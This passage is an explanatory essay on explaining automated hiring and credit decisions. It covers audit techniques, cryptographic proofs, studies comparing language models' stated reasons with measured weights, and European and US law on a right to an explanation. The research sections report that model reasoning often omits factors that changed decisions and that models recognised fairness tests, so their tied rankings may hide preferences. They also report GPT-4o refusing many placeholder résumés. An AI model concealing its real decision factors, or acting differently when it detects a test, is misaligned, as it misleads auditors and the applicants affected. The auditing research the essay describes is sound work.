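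Rule of Thumb also depends more on modelling choices than Rawal and colleagues suggest, because the sum is itself a model that they fit to Amazon's rankings. An auditor has to choose the shape of each fⱼ and how often to hide features. The sum has no terms for combinations of features, so it can't exactly reproduce a rule like "experience, and the test, and no gap". Its advantage over an ordinary stand-in is that the auditor can read the fitted model directly, without a second approximation by LIME or SHAP.

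### What more access can prove

An examiner who can query a system has better options. Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing acceptance rates for different groups in data she has chosen. But *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit required, which is a reason not to ignore them completely. The paper leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future research. An examiner can reasonably use a company's explanation to decide what to test first, as long as she doesn't treat it as a finding.

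With the source code and training data, she can also check whether the company ran its explanation method properly, and retrain the model with other settings. Companies often resist giving this access to protect trade secrets. Even when they allow it, she may not have the staff to examine a system that a large team built, and she still has no correct explanation to compare with the company's.

A company could also show the examiner one model and use another for its customers. With a cryptographic commitment, the company publishes a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and no other weights can feasibly match it. If the company later has to prove that a decision came from the committed model, it can't substitute a different one without being detected.

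*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which allow someone to prove that a calculation is correct without disclosing the private data behind it. A bank first commits to its model. Each applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that the bank calculated the explanation from the committed weights with the agreed settings. The bank and the applicant each supply a random number used to select LIME's altered cases, so the bank can't keep only the cases that suit it.

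For small two-layer neural networks, the bank's server needed at most about 1.5 minutes per proof, while the applicant's check took 0.12 seconds. A variant that first searches for the nearest case with a different decision took almost five minutes per proof. These times are practical for loans, but the networks had only 16 units per layer and the random forests had five or six trees, so the results don't show how long a proof would take for a large commercial model.

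| Remedy | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | How the system decides the cases the examiner submits | Whether customers get the same model |
| Access to model, code and data | How the company built the model and calculated its explanations | Which of several valid explanations to prefer |
| Committed model, with proof of each decision | That every decision comes from the same model | Whether that model is fair |
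| Proof of explanation | That the explanation comes from the committed model and agreed method | Whether the method answers the applicant's question |
| Proof of training | That the model comes from committed data and a stated procedure | Whether the data and the prediction target are suitable |

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a model that a company has trained to discriminate while producing harmless explanations. They suggest a proof of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees. With such a proof, an employer could show, without revealing its data, that it had followed the stated training procedure. But the proof would still be valid if the data consisted of ratings by supervisors who mark people down for career gaps.

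## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

An employer can also screen applications without training its own model. It can paste each one into a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask whether to interview the applicant and why. The answer includes reasons in plain English, which an applicant may find more convincing than a chart of SHAP values. But a language model generates these reasons like all its text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and this process doesn't guarantee that they match what determined the decision.

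### Measuring weights from behaviour

The hiring screen has one coefficient for career gaps, whereas none of a language model's billions of parameters is reserved for them. The model uses the same parameters for unrelated tasks, such as translating poems. Nobody defined its features in advance, so anything in an application can affect the result, including the applicant's hobbies or tone. How much a gap counts may depend on the job description, the employer's instructions and the rest of the application.

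An investigator can still measure a weight from outside. She writes many applications that differ in the features she wants to study, records the model's choices, and fits a regression to them. If the model chooses between two candidates, A and B, the usual equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks A, and each *d* is the difference between A and B on one feature. The constant b₀ measures any preference for the first candidate on the list. This is the same logistic regression that lenders use, except that she fits it to the model's decisions instead of to what borrowers later did.

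Suppose the coefficients are 1.5 for experience, 2 for a passed test and −1 for a career gap, and b₀ is zero. Candidate A has experience and no gap but failed the test. Candidate B passed the test but has a gap and no experience. Experience adds 1.5 in A's favour, the test subtracts 2, and B's gap adds 1. The total is 0.5, which gives A a 62% chance of being picked. If the model picks A and writes that it did so for her unbroken career, its stated reason differs from the measured main reason, which is experience.

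Like other stand-in models, the regression can miss rules that combine features, and its coefficients hold only for the cases and instructions the investigator tried. She can check the coefficients by using them to predict choices left out of the regression, or by changing a feature and running the language model again.

### Stated reasons against measured ones

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four fairly small language models, each with and without extended reasoning, on choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four features, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to pick an option and name the one feature that mattered most.

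Regressions fitted to language models' choices on 400 problems predicted 80.4% of their choices on 100 new ones. The feature that a model gave as its reason matched the regression's strongest feature only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for one model choosing software to 85% for another choosing policies. Asking the model in a separate conversation to score each feature's importance produced about the same rate, 61.3%. Extended reasoning raised the rate on every topic for three of the four models but lowered it for the fourth.

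Some of these mismatches are harmless, because two features can matter almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two features were closest in importance, the model's answer differed from the regression's 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. To test which answer was better, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and deleted one feature at a time. Deleting the regression's feature changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the stated one changed it in 36.0%, so the stated reasons were often relevant but not the most important. The models also rarely named an obviously irrelevant feature. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models named symmetry in 0.3% of cases.

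The choices themselves were not very stable. Across repeats of the same problem with the options and features reordered, two answers gave the same option only 73% of the time. A single stated reason can't fully describe the tendencies of a model like this.

In an older experiment on immigration, *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) compared the criteria that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated with those measured from their choices. They asked the models which applicant the United States should admit from each of 10,000 random pairs of fictional applicants, and interviewed both models about their criteria. The table shows some of the coefficients alongside those from an earlier experiment on people.

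| Comparison | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man rather than woman | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| From Iraq rather than India | −0.63 | −0.09 | +0.36 |
| Doctor rather than janitor | +0.74 | +1.95 | +2.68 |
| Has a job contract rather than plans to look for work | +0.61 | +2.37 | +4.39 |

In its interview, GPT-3.5 generated the answer that "gender should not influence immigration decisions". Yet its gender coefficient implies a 58% chance of choosing a woman over an otherwise identical man. The figure is 63% for GPT-4 and 53% for people. The answer is not a false report of how GPT-3.5 decides, because it is about what should count, but an official who read it would probably assume that the model's decisions followed this principle.

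In the interviews, GPT-4 also suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny and security checks", but with everything else equal, its choices slightly favoured applicants from Iraq and Sudan over those from India. Employment plans, the biggest factor, were important in both the interviews and the choices. Mao and Zhao held the interviews in a chat window but requested one-word choices through a programming interface, so some of the differences may come from the setting.

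### Credit explanations against SHAP

SHAP is another way to check a language model's reasons. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to estimate the chance that LendingClub borrowers would repay, based on 21 features. They calculated SHAP values for 250 loans, which took about 440 runs of the model per loan. Separately, they asked each model whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

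All three models answered that a high ratio of debt to income counts against a borrower. The SHAP values matched this answer for two of them, but for the third, Gemma-2-9B, they showed that high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. A borrower with heavy debts would have read that the debts hurt her application when they had apparently helped it. For the loan's risk grade, the stated direction of the effect matched the measured one for all three models.

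The paper's abstract concludes that the explanations often fail to match SHAP, but its analysis finds that they often do match, and it discusses only two features in detail. The question was also about loan applications in general, not the model's own estimates. Gemma gave a reasonable account of how lending works, which is part of the danger because such an account is easy to mistake for an explanation of the decision.

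These comparisons take a lot of computation for models that write text, but much less for "System 1" models, a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and no written reasons. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev in September 2026, and several other firms then published similar models. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) ran five System 1 models on 512 altered versions of an input in about one to three seconds, fast enough to calculate SHAP values while someone waits.

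The numbers these models return can mislead in their own way. Alongside the probabilities comes a "confidence" score, which for most of the models is

confidence = 1 − H(p) / ln K

where *K* is the number of possible answers and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. In one medical example, probabilities of 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3% gave a confidence of 0.632. That figure does not mean that the model is right 63% of the time. It only restates the three probabilities. Delaunay also found that putting two questions in one request changed between 12% and 22% of the smallest model's yes/no answers, though almost none of a larger model's.

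### Teaching a model to report its weights

The studies so far compared a model's reasons with weights that the researchers had to infer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, instead gave models weights that they had chosen themselves. They invented 100 characters, each with a different type of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on five features, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each feature the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each character picked the option with the larger value of

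w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where the *w*'s are the weights and the *x*'s are the option's features on a common scale.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training data never included the weights. Then they had each model make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to measure the weights it used. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily it weighed each feature. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them.

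In a second round, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Finally, they tested preferences they had not trained into the models. They used 100 new characters with new types of decision, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and measured the weights that the models used for these choices. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

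| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and measured weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported and measured weights | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| Reported and measured weights, native preferences | .46 | .40 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | .71 | .70 |

To test whether the models had done well just by guessing what most people want in a condo, the researchers put the same questions to the original versions of both models, which had never seen the characters' choices. The original models' reports correlated at only .10 and −.01 with the trained models' measured weights.

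This is the best evidence that a language model can describe its own weights, and that practice in one set of decisions helps with others. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about .80. But a correlation of .54 still allows serious mistakes. If the reported and measured weights followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero, about 32% of the reports would have the wrong sign, so that a penalty would look like an advantage. At .75, about 23% would still have the wrong sign.

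The experiment also tested general weights, not the reasons for a particular decision. It shows what a model can report when asked for numbers, which is different from what it mentions when explaining a rejection. Each task was a choice between two options with a few clear features, while an application contains much more information.

### Whether the reports are introspection

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models used introspection to report their weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to assume introspection in similar experiments. They set two conditions for it. First, the report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone (privileged access). Second, the model must represent its own internal states, not merely be affected by them. A simple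 alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high would often be right without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

Singh and colleagues then re-examined two other kinds of experiment. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Singh's team showed that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. When the team broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

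In another experiment, researchers altered a model's activations directly and tested whether it could detect the change. Singh and colleagues added cases where only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards an idea. The four open models they tested often wrongly reported tampering in these cases, which suggests that they could detect something unusual but not identify it.

Singh and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with Macbeth and the condos, but they credit it with strong controls against guessing from the input. Like Plunkett and colleagues, they caution that the model's reports may come from stored knowledge. Training that gave Macbeth a preference for low ceilings may also have taught the model to describe him as having that preference, so it could report the preference without checking how it decides.

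An applicant might not care about the difference as long as the description is accurate, but it matters more when the model's behaviour changes. If an employer rewrites the model's instructions and career gaps start to count twice as much, a stored description might not change to match. It might also omit something unusual, such as a name, that changed the decision in her case. Someone would have to keep comparing the model's reports with its choices to find these errors.

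### Factors that the reasons leave out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected an applicant can read this reasoning, but it may leave out factors that affected the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for such factors. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifts the model's decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, a threshold they chose. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

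To start the search, a language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, it writes two versions of every application, one with more of the factor and one with less. The model under test decides on both. When the two decisions differ, another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor.

To see whether the changes favour one direction, the researchers use McNemar's test, which ignores every pair where the two decisions are the same:

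statistic = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here *a* is the number of applications that succeed only in the first version, and *b* the number that succeed only in the second. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 applications with and without a career gap. If 60 succeed only without the gap and 20 only with it, the statistic is 40² / 80 = 20, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the numbers were 42 and 38, it would be 0.2, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Since testing many factors will produce some significant results by chance, the researchers divide the 5% by the number of factors. With 50 factors, the statistic for each would have to reach about 10.8.

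One study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed pairs of financially identical applications, one mentioning a majority religion and the other a minority religion. It approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the version it rejected, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the version it approved. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between the two versions.

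That percentage overstates the omission somewhat, because some decisions would have flipped by chance. The reported gap and significance level imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, religion accounts for the surplus of about 90. The model cited religion in only about 43 cases. Even after allowing for chance, then, its reasoning left out religion in at least half of the decisions that religion changed.

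Most of the biases were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. An effect of 3.7 points means 37 more approvals per 1,000 applications, which few applicants would notice but a large lender should. A third of the estimates are uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minority applicants. Less expectedly, two models were more likely to approve loans for people who wrote formally, and one preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it.

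Under the 30% threshold, a factor can count as unverbalized even if the model cites it in a quarter of the flipped cases. A factor cited in 31% of them drops off the list, although the reasoning omitted it in the other 69%. Even a remark that religion is irrelevant counts as a citation. These rules help explain why Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan decisions it sometimes added that such facts were irrelevant. Grok's short list is therefore weak evidence that race affects its decisions less.

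Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and not to mention it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 that the model stated openly. However, it can't find a factor that nobody suggested, and the altered applications sometimes differ from the originals by more than intended.

### Looking inside the model

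The job applications came from an earlier study by Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, which also examined models' internal workings. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models gave neutral justifications in their reasoning throughout.

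For the open models, whose parameters anyone can download, Karvonen and Marks looked for the cause in the activations. They fed a model texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, along which the model seems to represent race. The position of an application's activations *v* along this direction is *v* · *u*. With some rescaling left out, the researchers then moved every application to the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

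v′ = v + (b − v · u) × u

If White applicants averaged 3 on this scale and Black applicants averaged 1, every applicant would get a 2, and the rest of the activations would stay the same. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

This is stronger evidence than a model's stated reasons, because the decisions changed when the researchers removed only the direction for race inside the model. That change showed that the model was using the information, or at least something closely tied to it, while finding the direction would have shown only that the information was available.

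The method is most useful when there is no name to swap. In one test, the applications had no names but mentioned membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from one with mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). The models treated the two groups of applicants differently, but an employer could attribute this to the colleges' reputations. When the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had found in unrelated texts, the difference shrank significantly. This suggests that the college was a proxy for race.

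An outsider can't make this edit to a commercial model whose parameters are secret. The edit can also damage the model. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than half a percentage point for two of the models, but by up to 3.7 points for others. The researchers also had to choose which characteristics to look for, and they chose race and gender, so the method would not have revealed a preference for Spanish speakers.

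### How the audit affects the result

Newer tests of hiring decisions examine outputs, which also works with commercial models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 Japanese résumés under men's and women's names. Identical résumés with a woman's name scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference. Replacing the name with a placeholder eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused to answer 42% of the time, apparently because the placeholder triggered a safety filter.

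Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups, after correcting for the number of tests. They sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the names signalled race and gender. The models had to rate one application, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applications.

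Being first on the list moved a candidate up by an average of 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Position seems to matter at least as much as demographics, but the uncertainty is too great to say that it matters more. An auditor who happened to list one group first more often could easily mistake the effect of position for discrimination.

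Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When all four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time, and 89% of the time they later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show whether the models had racial preferences or were hiding them. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications of varying quality, which the models rarely described as tests.

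In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The researchers nearly misinterpreted this result, because the Black names in that sample were attached to weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01 points.

Their result doesn't show that these models are fair enough to use in hiring. They used minimal prompts and switched off extended reasoning where they could. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias until they added details about the company to their prompts. The two studies tested different models, so it is unclear whether the newer models are fairer or the prompts were too simple to bring out a bias. An employer could check its own system for bias by testing it with the job descriptions and instructions it uses, and by shuffling the order of the candidates.

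## The legal right to an explanation

A rejected applicant's right to an explanation depends on where she lives and what she applied for. European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some fully automated decisions. American federal law entitles people to reasons when a lender turns them down, whether or not a computer made the decision, but it has no general equivalent for job applications.

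### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

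People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). The hiring screen falls under both articles if nobody reviews its rejections, because the regulation's preamble lists recruitment without human intervention as an example. Article 22 may not apply if an official has real power to change the result. The Austrian employment service won its case over the jobseeker model on this ground.

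For years, lawyers disagreed about whether these articles together created a right to an explanation. Only the preamble mentions "an explanation of the decision", and a preamble helps judges interpret a law but creates no rights. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, finding "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). The court reasoned that people who don't understand a decision can't effectively contest it.

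### Scores that somebody else uses

Many people never deal with the company that scores them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sends scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. SCHUFA could argue that it made no decision, and a bank could argue that it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, which would leave the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, closed this gap. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

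Courts differ on how heavily a lender must rely on a credit score for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. In *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025), the regional court of Nürnberg-Fürth held that Article 22 applies only if the lender relies solely or decisively on the score, without consulting other information. The administrative court in Wiesbaden was less strict when the SCHUFA case returned from the CJEU. It found that the bank had relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, even though the bank had also considered other factors.

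An applicant also needs evidence that somebody made a decision about them. In June 2026, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled in the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with bad scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain his score, and a lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because such scores generally mattered a great deal. The higher court overturned that judgment because nobody had established that the company had made a particular decision about him, and the possibility that it had was not enough. So someone who suspects that a score has harmed them may have to prove the harm before finding out how the agency calculated the score.

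### The €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit.

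Equal weights would have told her little about which facts mattered, as the university dean's ratings showed. The larger problem was that the explanation contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court asked an expert what she would need, and he listed four things:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

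He also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The CJEU took a narrower view, deciding that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The agency must also explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

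Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this test, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even the hiring screen's one-line formula leads readers to think that a good record can make up for a career gap, which supports the court's view. The formula can still be useful, because an applicant or her adviser could use it with the threshold to check the employer's explanation. But she can't count on getting them, since the judgment quotes official guidelines that a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

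The judges then suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An example of such a counterfactual explanation is "Without the career gap, you would have had an interview." The suggestion leaves the decision to the Austrian court and does not make every counterfactual sufficient.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that this blanket exception is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep something secret must now give it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests in each case and can order full or partial disclosure, so CK may not see everything it sees. The same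 applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

### What courts and regulators have ordered

The Wiesbaden court had to apply both judgments to the case of a woman who had asked for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court decided in November 2025 that SCHUFA must tell her which kinds of data it used, rank them by their influence on her score, and explain how changes in that data would alter the score. SCHUFA does not have to disclose its formula, exact coefficients or comparison groups. The parties could appeal.

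SCHUFA must also explain why each kind of data helps to predict repayment, so it has to partly justify the model as well as describe it. If SCHUFA counted frequent house moves against an applicant, it would have to give some reason to think that people who move often are less likely to repay. It wouldn't have to show that using this pattern was fair.

In April 2025, SCHUFA announced that a new score with twelve criteria and published points would replace a system with more than 250 possible factors. The judges saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to keep the old method so secret when it was about to let people calculate their own scores.

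Other German courts have reached different conclusions about weights. In April 2025, a regional court in Bayreuth decided that people can find out which inputs count and how heavily, and that trade secrecy does not prevent this, according to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database. Earlier that month, a Munich court had let a company keep its algorithm secret and found no duty to explain a score when there is no automated decision under Article 22 (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

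The Dutch data protection authority has proposed more detailed guidance, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes. Under the draft, companies should give everyone a general explanation in advance, covering the kinds of data and their overall weighting. On request, they should give a specific explanation covering the person's own data, the weighting of factors in her case, and intermediate results such as scores. The authority also wants companies to avoid words like "may" and "possibly", as in "a career gap may have affected your application". It planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

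Regulators have begun to fine companies that fail to explain automated decisions. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically refused credit card applications and then failed to explain the refusals properly when customers asked. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) presents the case as a practical consequence of the two CJEU judgments.

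A much larger fine followed in August 2026, when the Dutch authority ordered Uber to pay €824,990,000. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that the Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions because no human took part in them.

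The authority also found that Uber had not sufficiently informed drivers about the automated decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* interprets this to mean that telling drivers their account is blocked does not count as an explanation. The published findings do not separate the part of the fine for poor information from the part for the decisions themselves, or specify whether Uber would have had to disclose the weight of a rating. Uber has appealed. It has argued that the fine is disproportionate, and told reporters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

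In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, the basis for the fine, from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

### Newer European rules

A company can often avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision. Two newer EU laws make this harder.

From 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies to any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the result. The article does not mention weights or counterfactuals, so courts will probably have to decide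 whether "logic" means the same as in the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a significant decision about a person on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one for recruitment, credit scoring or public benefits. If the person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Like the credit directive, the article covers decisions that a human makes with a computer's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

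The legislature originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so the earlier one matters for hiring and credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, in a section on remedies, but it depends on the high-risk category. An applicant who invoked it before December 2027 could expect an employer to reply that the rules for that category don't apply yet.

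The AI Act might not apply to the hiring screen at all, because a formula whose coefficients a manager chose by hand is probably not an AI system under the Act's definition. Such a formula can still reject people as automatically as a neural network can, and the GDPR does not distinguish between the two.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, covers refusals, closed accounts and unfavourable changes to existing credit. A lender must normally notify an applicant within 30 days and either include the principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

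Under Regulation B, a lender that denies credit can't just tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If a lender used the hiring screen's formula, "you scored 5 and needed 6" would break the rule, while "gap in employment" would probably satisfy it. The lender must give reasons that describe factors it actually considered, and it can't leave out a principal reason because that reason looks strange. For example, under the official commentary, a lender that considered the age of an applicant's car must name it as a reason even if she can't see how it relates to repayment.

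However, the lender does not have to explain that connection or disclose how many points she lost or what would have changed the decision. The Wiesbaden court's order is stricter about explaining the connection and what would have changed the decision, but not about disclosing the exact numbers.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, addressed complex models in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by arguing that its model is too complicated to understand. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender relying on them must be able to check their accuracy. In the second, from 2023, it told lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that reason doesn't fit. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing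 history" would probably be too vague.

Both circulars interpret the law and create no new duties. A later administration can withdraw them much more easily than it can change the regulation, but lenders would still have to give applicants specific and accurate reasons.

Minnesota has come closest to requiring companies to give advice. Since July 2025, its privacy law has let people who face a significant decision based on profiling ask for the reason. If feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do to get one in future. They can correct wrong data and have the company reconsider the decision. The law exempts banks and credit unions, so many borrowers can't use it.

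### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now justify many automated decisions by their own legitimate interests, without needing a contract, a law or consent. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result and get a human review (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). The data protection regulator consulted on updated guidance between March and May 2026 (ICO, 2026).

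The main European and American rules differ most in whether they require weights or a counterfactual:

| Rule | Decisions covered | Criteria | Weights | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Significant and solely automated | Yes | Courts disagree | May be sufficient |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Probably, as part of the "logic" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
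| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on high-risk AI | Main elements of the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Regulation B | Adverse credit decisions, automated or not | Principal reasons only | No | No |
| Minnesota's privacy law | Significant decisions based on profiling | Yes | No | Yes, if feasible |

None of these rules expressly requires a company to show that its criteria are fair. Discrimination law deals with that separately.

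### Whether technical explanations are enough

European courts and regulators have given some support to the idea that a company could meet these duties by attaching SHAP values or a counterfactual to every refusal. The Wiesbaden court's order to rank factors by influence is close to a request for feature attributions, and the Dutch draft suggests explaining both the weightings and how the data would have to change to alter the decision. But the Dutch authority also warns that companies may need to supplement these techniques.

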